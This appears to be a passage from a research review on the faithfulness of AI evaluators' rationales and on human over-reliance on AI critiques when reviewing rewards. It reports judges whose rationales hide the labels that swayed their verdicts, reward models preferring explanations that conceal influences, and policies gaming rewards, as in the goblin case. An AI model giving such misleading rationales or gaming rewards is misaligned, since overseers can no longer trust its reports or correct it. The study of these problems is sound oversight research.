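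There is some reason to doubt Gemini-3-Pro's 5.6%, because the model also wrote the reference rationales and judged the matches. On HelpSteer3, it wrote each reference by merging three people's reviews, so those references are at least tied to human reasons. On the study's other two benchmarks, it was given only the correct preference and instructed to support it, using tone, brevity or formatting if the answers had no important differences. Those references are therefore justifications written after the fact, the kind of text whose reliability is in question. Gemini-3-Pro's spurious correctness was below 2% on both of those benchmarks.

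The researchers checked the matching step against human judgment. People re-examined 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales, and Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.90. But people used the same Gemini-written references, and none of the rationales they examined was Gemini's own, so the check supports the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B much better than it supports Gemini's lead.

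### Other ways to grade a rationale

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stay closer to what people wrote. They had GPT-5 split HelpSteer3's human reviews into separate points and kept the items with three to seven points. Each of 19 models then listed five reasons for its preference, and another model matched these with the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a broad remark couldn't earn credit more than once. A model's final score is the average share of human points it recovered.

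Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5-thinking's 11.7% spurious correctness, because a rationale passes the *R-Align* test if it names the decisive factors, even if it leaves out everything else, while Wang and colleagues count every point. They also limit models to five reasons, so a model can recover at most 71% of the points on an item that has seven. Strong models probably name the main reason most of the time and miss many of the secondary ones.

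One of their examples shows why the distinction matters for training. A user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human reviewers preferred the second answer, noting that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while the second didn't mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second answer and identified three of those four points. The smaller o3-mini chose it too but identified none of them. It credited the answer for a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. A policy trained against such an evaluator could learn to write the heading and ignore the limit.

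Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that matching a rationale to a reference also has a weakness, because a valid rationale can differ from the reference and one that resembles it can rest on unsupported claims. They instead grade rationales without a reference, on three qualities. Soundness is whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from its premises. Coverage is whether the rationale addresses the important issues, which a separate model lists before seeing the rationale. Decision support is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

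For decision support, each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$, and the comparison on that criterion is a number $d_k$ from −1 (favoring answer B) to 1 (favoring answer A). The verdict $v$ is 1 for A and −1 for B. The rationale settles some of the comparisons, and the rest could take any value. Support for the verdict is the worst case among the remaining possibilities:

$$B(v)=\min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k$$

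Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and layout 0.3, and a rationale for preferring A establishes only that A has the better layout. In the worst case, B is better on correctness, and the rationale's support for A is $0.3-0.7=-0.4$. The rationale is true but doesn't justify the verdict. This calculation helps a reviewer see what the evaluator left out, but it depends on other models to verify the claims and list the issues. A rationale could also pass all three tests without having had any effect on the score.

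### Labels that change the verdict but not the rationale

Researchers can test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing something that shouldn't matter. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added an invented label to each text, such as a sentence stating that it was written in 2025 or in 1950, and then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

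On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and the other old, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. The labels must therefore have changed its choice on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. GPT-4o never mentioned them in its rationales, which explained the choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges with more kinds of labels. The table shows the date-label results for four of them. "Shift" is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped. "Mentions" is the percentage of rationales that referred to the date.

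| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentions | Stories: shift | Stories: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |

The largest shift for date labels was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on stories, and none of its rationales mentioned the date. Labels describing an author as educated or uneducated had effects of up to 74 points.

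A faithful judge would mention the date only when it made a difference, so a judge with a 32-point shift should mention it in at least 32% of rationales. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57% of rationales for factual answers, which is high enough, although these may not be the cases where it made a difference. A judge that showed any of these shifts but never mentioned the date was not faithful.

Rationales can also mention factors that had little effect on the verdict. Labels giving the author's ethnicity hardly affected Qwen3-235B's choices on factual answers (a shift of 3 points), but 46% of its rationales mentioned them. A reviewer relying on the rationales would have suspected a racial bias that had little effect on the verdicts and missed most of the preference for recent stories.

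The prompt in these experiments required each judge to give its choice before its reason. Language models write from left to right, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. Generative reward models write their reasons first, so those reasons can influence the score. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting explanations written after a verdict, but weaker evidence about explanations written before one.

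The invented labels are also a proxy for the biases that matter in training, where nobody attaches a date to the policy's answers. But a policy can write some cues like these into its answers. In the earlier study, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when a label attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. A policy might get a similar benefit by claiming expertise, though neither study tested this.

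Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn this kind of experiment into a formal requirement, which they call cue invariance. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ an irrelevant cue and $r$ the verdict. A cue-invariant judge satisfies

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C)=\Pr(r \mid X)$$

and its explanations must stay the same on average too, in whatever properties the researchers measure. They describe this as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A judge could ignore every cue in the test and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its verdict.

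Their experiments also compare ways of eliciting reasons. Five small open models judged pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases with the same content, so that neither deserved to win. In one test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. When the judges gave a verdict with a brief explanation, the padding moved 4 to 11% of verdicts toward the longer summary. When they first reasoned through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was larger, at 9 to 14%, and more of their explanations reflected the padding (for instance, by treating the extra length as useful detail). In a third procedure, the judges wrote notes with quotations, could not change them afterward, and had to base their scores only on those notes. This reduced the shift to 2% or less.

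So reasoning before the verdict isn't enough by itself, but making the judge commit to specific evidence seems to help. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals, so its ranking of the three procedures is better supported than its exact figures. The strictest procedure also produced many more ties, which was correct for equivalent summaries. But when the difference between two answers is small but real, a tie gives the policy no signal to prefer the better one.

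### Changing the reasoning

A more direct test interferes with the reasoning itself. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes one for reasoning models in general, and it would work equally well on an evaluator that reasons before its verdict. Researchers cut off the reasoning after $k$ tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens, and average the differences:

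$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose an evaluator has a 73% probability of preferring the neat loan answer before it writes anything, and that probability stays at 73% throughout its rationale. The measure is then zero, and the rationale did not affect the choice.

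Neither a zero nor a high value is enough to establish whether the stated reasons explain the score. The evaluator may have weighed those reasons internally before writing them down, even if the value is zero. A high value may come from a sentence announcing the verdict, which would make that verdict more likely whatever reasons came before it.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers changed one criterion in an evaluator's instructions to favor a particular answer, and as a control they only reworded the criterion. By the end of the evaluator's reasoning, the real change had raised the log-odds of the favored answer by 4.58 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 98. This effect was much larger than that of rewording. Some of it came directly from the instructions, so the researchers also replayed the reasoning by itself to isolate its contribution.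 This raised the log-odds by 2.75, which multiplies the odds by about 16, so the reasoning clearly affected the evaluator's preference. However, reviewers can't read this reasoning because the evaluator compresses it into internal vectors.

Asking the evaluator afterwards to explain its score may not help a reviewer much. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led it to omit something from its answer, then asked it why. They sorted the replies by whether they disclosed the hint's influence, invented another reason or evaded the question. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning changed the answers, but the models' explanations did not acknowledge it.

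Training can make such omissions more common. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), researchers collected pairs of responses that reached the same answer, where only one acknowledged the influence of a cue in the prompt. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, preferred the response that hid the influence between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the responses. Pan and colleagues attribute "faithfulness bias," like length bias, to the tension between optimizing a reward and reasoning well. If developers trained an evaluator's rationales with rewards like GPT-4o's, they would teach it to leave out influences that reviewers need to know about.

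### Flaws that models detect but do not state

An evaluator may also have information that it leaves out of its rationale. Saunders and colleagues measured this in 2022 by training one model to write answers, critique them, and judge whether they contained a flaw. Using the same model for all three tasks rules out the possibility that the judge was better trained than the critic.

To put the three abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to each question and compared ways of choosing between them. The generator score, G, is the average quality of an answer chosen at random. The discriminator score, D, is the average quality when the model's own yes-or-no judgment decides. For the critique score, C, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique is chosen. The difference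 between D and C is part of what the researchers call the generator-discriminator-critique gap. When D is higher than C, the model could tell which answer was worse more reliably than it could show a person why.

The difference was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, and negative for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, it stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. It may have shrunk on most of the synthetic tasks, but it moved the other way on reading comprehension. Larger models wrote better critiques but also detected flaws better, so there was no clear trend toward models stating everything they could detect.

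The test somewhat favored critiques, because a person filtered out the invalid ones but didn't filter the yes-or-no judgments. This makes the judgments' advantage on summaries more impressive. Giving the person eight critiques per answer reduced that advantage but didn't seem to eliminate it.

However, a model may detect that an answer is flawed without being able to name a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize the style of a labeler whose answers often have problems, and mark an answer down for that reason alone. In that case, there is no hidden critique to extract. The score is still informative, but it rests on a statistical association that a reviewer couldn't check and probably wouldn't accept.

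*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) finds a similar gap in 64 newer open models. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human preferences from a judge's internal activations. On pairs designed to fool judges, the probe clearly did better than the judge's own verdict. This advantage appeared mostly where superficial features strongly predicted the human labels, and it largely disappeared on tasks with a detailed rubric. The study does not establish whether the judges used the information the probe found. It also compares activations with verdicts, not rationales, so it shows only that a judge's output can leave out useful information.

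This gap creates the opposite danger from an unfaithful rationale, because a reviewer may overturn a correct score that comes with a thin rationale. Developers then have to choose between a more accurate score and one that people can follow. Saunders and colleagues see reasons to prefer the score people can follow. A discriminator trained on mistaken labels may favor misleading answers, and without critiques nobody would notice. Critiques can also reveal problems that labelers don't know about. If no labeler knows about a common security vulnerability, a discriminator trained on their labels won't penalize it, but a critic might still describe it, and people could then confirm it.

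### Checking the answer and testing the evaluator

The main reply to the worry that evaluators cite wrong grounds is that better models do so less often. Lai and colleagues found lower rates of spurious correctness in more capable models and in most models that reason at length before answering. On HelpSteer3, the rate fell from 20.5% for GPT-5-chat to 11.7% for GPT-5-thinking, and from 44.8% to 34.9% between two versions of a small Qwen3 model. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, as its rate rose from 24.9% in the chat version to 29.5% in the thinking version. Current evaluators are stronger than all of these models, so their rates may well be lower.

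This reply does little to address the worry about causes, because a more capable model can write better reasons whether or not they produced the score. If its stated reasons improve faster than its scoring, reviewers will find it harder to notice a bias, because fewer of those reasons will contain giveaways like the bullet points. There is little evidence on current evaluators, since the label experiments used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

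A better reply is that a reviewer often doesn't need to know what caused the score. The misapplied interest rate in the loan table is a real mistake even if it didn't affect the evaluator, and confirming it is enough to correct that one reward. The objection therefore applies mainly to rationales used to diagnose an evaluator, and much less to critiques used to judge an answer.

Finding out what caused a score requires an experiment, but it can be small. In the loan example, the neat wrong answer scored 1.5 and the plain correct one 0.5. The reviewer could put the correct answer into a table, write the wrong one out as plain text, and have the evaluator score both.

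| | With a table | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 1.5 | 0.3 |

With these invented scores, the table adds 1.2 points and correctness only 0.2, regardless of the stated rationale. The rewritten answers should otherwise be as similar as possible, and scoring a few harmless rewordings would show how much scores vary with wording alone. The method also works on reward models that give no reasons. When a rationale is available, even an untrustworthy one can suggest which feature to vary first.

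## The case that reviewers trust critiques too readily

A reviewer will run such an experiment only if they already doubt the evaluator, and a convincing rationale makes doubt less likely. The objection is that AI help makes people agree with the AI more often, which improves their decisions when the AI is right and worsens them when it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, reviewers can become more accurate on average while catching fewer of its errors, even though the purpose of reviewing rewards is to catch those errors.

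### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. One reviewer sees only the answers and scores, while another of equal skill also sees the evaluator's rationales. The table compares their decisions, using invented numbers.

| | Score is right (900) | Score is wrong (100) |
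|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | 800 without rationales, 880 with | Over-reliance: 40 without, 70 with |
| Reviewer rejects it | Under-reliance: 100 without, 20 with | 60 without, 30 with |

The rationales raise the number of correct decisions from 860 to 910, but they halve the number of errors caught, from 60 to 30.

With rationales, the reviewer makes 50 fewer mistakes overall, wrongly rejecting 80 fewer good rewards but missing 30 more bad ones. The additional missed errors may still do more harm than the wrong rejections would have, because they all come from one evaluator and may share a bias, while the wrong rejections may be little more than noise. Each missed error is also a lost chance to discover the bias and fix the evaluator.

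The reviewer without the rationales missed 40 errors, so the rationales did not cause all 70 misses. Measuring their effect therefore requires comparing people who see the rationales with people who don't, on the same items.

Reviewers who trust a false critique make a good reward worse, whereas trusting a rationale too readily leaves a bad reward in place. Reviewers may also look for fewer errors themselves once they have a critique, as the developers who worked from ChatGPT's code reviews seem to have done.

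Reviewers can also trust AI too little. At Anthropic, for example, reviewers have dismissed warnings that were correct.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these effects on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users and asked people to judge whether each was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

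The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Without help, individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

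But people did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest. This raised the number of correct verdicts on the 280 sentences from about 169 to about 200 and brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold and measured the gain on the same sentences, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

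Confidence routing sends people only the judgments where the evaluator's confidence is below a threshold. This is appealing for reviewing rewards because people can read only a small share of them, but it works only if the evaluator tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The fact-checker's accuracy implies about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so routing would never have shown those sentences to a person.

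A consistent bias makes this problem worse because the runs agree and confidence is high. In the loan example, the reward model gives the wrong answer a 73% chance of being preferred, so with a 62% threshold the reviewer would not see that comparison. Routing can find cases where an evaluator is unsure, but a team also needs to check a random sample of the confident ones.

### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

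The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 uncertain sentences. This was a demanding test because people were already better than the AI at judging them. The researchers ran ten experiments with separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments by individual raters in three of the groups.

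| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The last figure is an estimate that follows from the other two in its row, given how often the AI was right.

People who saw everything in the third row did slightly better on average than people without help, though the difference was not statistically significant. But their accuracy fell by about 16 points on the cases the AI got wrong. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the help was harmless.

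Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved average accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the quotations could be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. A program also checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, which prevented the AI from inventing quotations, though it could still choose misleading ones.

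Seeing the overall verdict together with the reasoning or a confidence score clearly lowered accuracy on the AI's errors. Seeing the verdict or the reasoning alone did not lower it significantly, although one of these results only just missed significance. This is worrying for rationales, because reviewers normally see them together with the score.

It also happened even though the tutorial warned raters that the assistant made mistakes and told them to be critical of it, and the interface labeled its output as experimental and possibly misleading.

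In another condition, raters saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This resembles debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides. Showing both outputs did not cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Average accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than for people without help. Raters may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other condition. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and the two arguments could not respond to each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) later reported better results from five experiments with 507 people. The DeepMind result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general.

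### Why the help stopped working

To see how much the quotations could improve the whole system, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from 264 people who had the quotations. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

Part of this gain probably came from practice. The researchers let people from the earlier experiments take part in the new one, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. A third round supports this explanation. Individual raters working without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining unaided people with the AI reached 90.3%. Adding quotations raised that figure only to 90.5%.

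On the uncertain sentences, the practiced raters were right 74.1% of the time without help. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. This is probably because the raters had learned to find and weigh evidence themselves, so they had less to gain from the AI. Its verdicts were still wrong on about 40% of these sentences and could mislead the raters.

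In a separate test, the researchers doubled raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters without help, the bonus raised accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than raters without help, so lack of effort doesn't fully explain their errors.

A team reviewing rewards would therefore have to keep testing its interface as its reviewers gain experience, because help that was useful when they were new might later make their reviews worse without anyone noticing.

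### Tests on a wider range of tasks

Rishub Jain, one of the study's lead authors, later worked on two broader tests. One, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 questions about knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. Routing questions between people and GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

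On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct and 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. So showing people both answers did no detectable harm, but it did little to help them correct the AI.

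The larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a more serious problem. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception, which are much closer to reward review than fact-checking is. Some people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet. Others worked through a task that Gemini had divided into parts and mostly filled in.

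| Majority vote of three people | All items | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with |
| Divided tasks from Gemini | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with |

Average accuracy barely changed, but people corrected only about three fifths as many of the AI's errors. The researchers had tried to prevent this by putting Sonnet's answers in random order and hiding its confidence. Even so, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was correct, people who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time on one deception test and 16% on a test of values.

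Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups might explain some of the drop. The assistants also lacked web search on two factual datasets where the comparison models had it. However, the pattern also appeared on unsafe agent plans, where people without help were good at the task. People recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two forms of help.

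People's independent judgments are worth having. The errors of people and models overlapped less than those of Sonnet and Gemini did, so a person's view added more information than a second model's. Choosing the correct answer whenever either unaided people or Sonnet had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But even the study's best routing method for each setup averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was more accurate.

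### Checking labels suggested by an AI

Two experiments from 2025 studied people who review AI-generated labels for datasets. Like someone reviewing rewards, they have to accept or change a judgment already on the screen.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote the claims themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which were paired with wrong claims.

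Having to enter the right figure mainly made people more reluctant to reject figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68%, against 66% without the requirement). The requirement had no clear effect on accuracy in a statistical model that accounted for people's characteristics and the time they spent. When most suggestions are correct, reluctance to reject them can improve average accuracy while letting more errors through.

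The bonus and the quality of the first three figures made no meaningful difference, but attitudes to AI did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. The more skeptical half were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain part of the difference.

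This finding matters for choosing reviewers. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favorably, may miss errors when they evaluate these systems themselves. A group of only skeptics would reject more good rewards, so a mixed group is probably better. Participants who had not taken the survey performed like those who viewed AI favorably, so a team that hires annotators in the usual way may get a fairly trusting group.

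People also caught some errors much more often than others. They rejected 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definitions. Many reward errors resemble the last kind, because recognizing them depends on knowing what the developers wanted to reward.

The other experiment dealt with labels that are open to interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community conversations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. In the main experiment, five people labeled each quotation with topics such as reasons for getting vaccinated. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when people hadn't seen its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had.

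The suggestions clearly changed the distribution of labels. One reason for getting vaccinated, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 appearances to 19. The labels may have become better or worse, since there was no independent correct answer to compare them with. People did not work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident and reported understanding the task better.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from people's labels moving toward them.

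A team reviewing rewards could easily overrate an evaluator by showing reviewers its scores and rationales, then measuring it against the reviewers' decisions. Adding more reviewers won't help if they all read the same text. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but they illustrate how a shared critique could produce agreement that looks like independent confirmation.

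### Changing the interface

The main reply to the objection is that over-reliance depends on how the interface presents the advice, so a better interface can reduce it. The DeepMind study supports this. When the AI was wrong, raters made far fewer mistakes if they saw quotations without the AI's conclusions. Other remedies have had mixed results.

**Pre-filled answers.** Schroeder and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's labels either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form. All five annotators chose a suggested label 38% of the time when the form highlighted it, compared with 8% without suggestions. The text versions also had a large effect, so a blank form doesn't prevent this influence if the suggestion is visible next to it. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT also started from its comments, so their judgments were not independent of the critic's.

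One text version called the labels "Suggested tags" and the other called them "Suggested tags from AI". People found the labels about equally helpful and mostly adopted them in both cases. DeepMind's more explicit warnings did not prevent over-reliance either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes disclaimers among measures that may reduce reliance by slowing people down, but these two experiments give little reason to depend on disclaimers.

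When reviewers must supply a corrected value, rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues propose having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another supply the correction. For rewards, the first reviewer would only flag suspicious scores, and someone else would work out the right label or repair the test. Accepting a bad score would then save the first reviewer no extra work.

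Requiring reviewers to write a reason may reveal little about whether they checked the item. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Their explanations on swapped trials were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a supervisor could not have used length or writing time to identify careless reviewers.

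**Judging first.** A person can record a decision before seeing any advice, a technique known as cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that this kind of interruption reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Studies summarized in *Is That Clear?* (2026) also found that users tend to dislike systems that make them deliberate, so satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to choosing an interface.

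In reward review, having reviewers judge an answer before they read the critique also leaves a record of what they thought without AI help. The team can see which decisions the critique changed and ask another person to examine those. But judging the answer unaided first uses up much of the time the critique was supposed to save. A team could limit the extra time by doing this only on a random sample.

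*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A good critique can meet this condition. In the loan example, a critic could quote the annual interest rate from the question and the monthly calculation from the table, without showing the score or saying which answer should win. The reviewer could compare the two quotations in seconds. A paragraph explaining why the table is financially sound would take longer to check and be easier to believe without checking.

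However, people don't always look at evidence when it is available. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, along with source documents they could open. Participants found the documents more useful than any other information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, and those who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations. A reviewer's screen should therefore show the relevant passage first, and perhaps hide the evaluator's argument until the reviewer has decided.

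### From fact-checking to rewards

Strong evidence from several tasks, models and interfaces shows that people can over-rely on AI advice. The size of the effect in reward review is much less certain, because most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, who often had only a few minutes per item. Professional reviewers may know the task better and have more time, though DeepMind's practiced raters still did worse when they saw the AI's full output.

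The remedy with the best support also suits some rewards better than others. Quotations helped with facts because the web provided evidence that the AI had not written. Reviewers of code can run it, and reviewers of arithmetic can redo a step. But when a reward is for kindness or the right tone, reviewers may have nothing to check except the answer itself. The critique is then mostly an argument, and they have to decide whether to accept it.

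Reviewers' mistakes may be especially harmful in these close cases. Wu trained reward models on data with 30% of the preference labels reversed. Reversing the clearest comparisons left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. If reviewers defer to the AI mainly when they are unsure, their mistakes will be concentrated in the closest comparisons.

Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. The AI was wrong on about 40% of DeepMind's uncertain sentences and on four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues used to measure performance. Someone who reviews a random sample of rewards may see far fewer errors and become less watchful. The experiments also used fixed sets of items, while a policy in training keeps moving toward answers that its evaluator overrates. Some of those answers will probably appeal to human reviewers for the same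 reasons.

A team can measure over-reliance by mixing rewards with known errors into its normal work. It would show reviewers the AI's advice on a random half of them and compare how many errors reviewers catch with and without it. With 100 known errors in each half, a drop as large as the one in the DeepMind study would be a little more than twice its standard error. The same test on correct rewards would measure how often reviewers reject good ones. The team should report the two results separately, because averaging them could hide a drop in errors caught.

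## The case for examining many rewards together

Some reward errors appear only as a habit across many answers, so a reviewer who judged every critique correctly would still miss them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that after training opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", apparently because that opening earned a high reward whatever came next. Many of the answers were truthful, and "Unfortunately" is a good way to begin some answers, so a critic reading only one would have had no reason to object.

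### The goblin case

The best-known example from a commercial model comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time, because a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

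OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", included an instruction to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made goblin mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

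The prompt explained part of this concentration, but not why goblins became more common from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected its training was the cause and used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the rewards of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of answers without them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favoring answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

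OpenAI had applied that reward only together with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to answers given without it. Mentions of creatures started out much rarer in those answers, but rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also used answers from its models as examples for further training, which reinforced the habit. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searching also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

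OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

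### Comparing rewards with and without a feature

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a formula for this kind of comparison. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ has some feature, such as a creature word, and 0 if it doesn't. The reward's preference for the feature is

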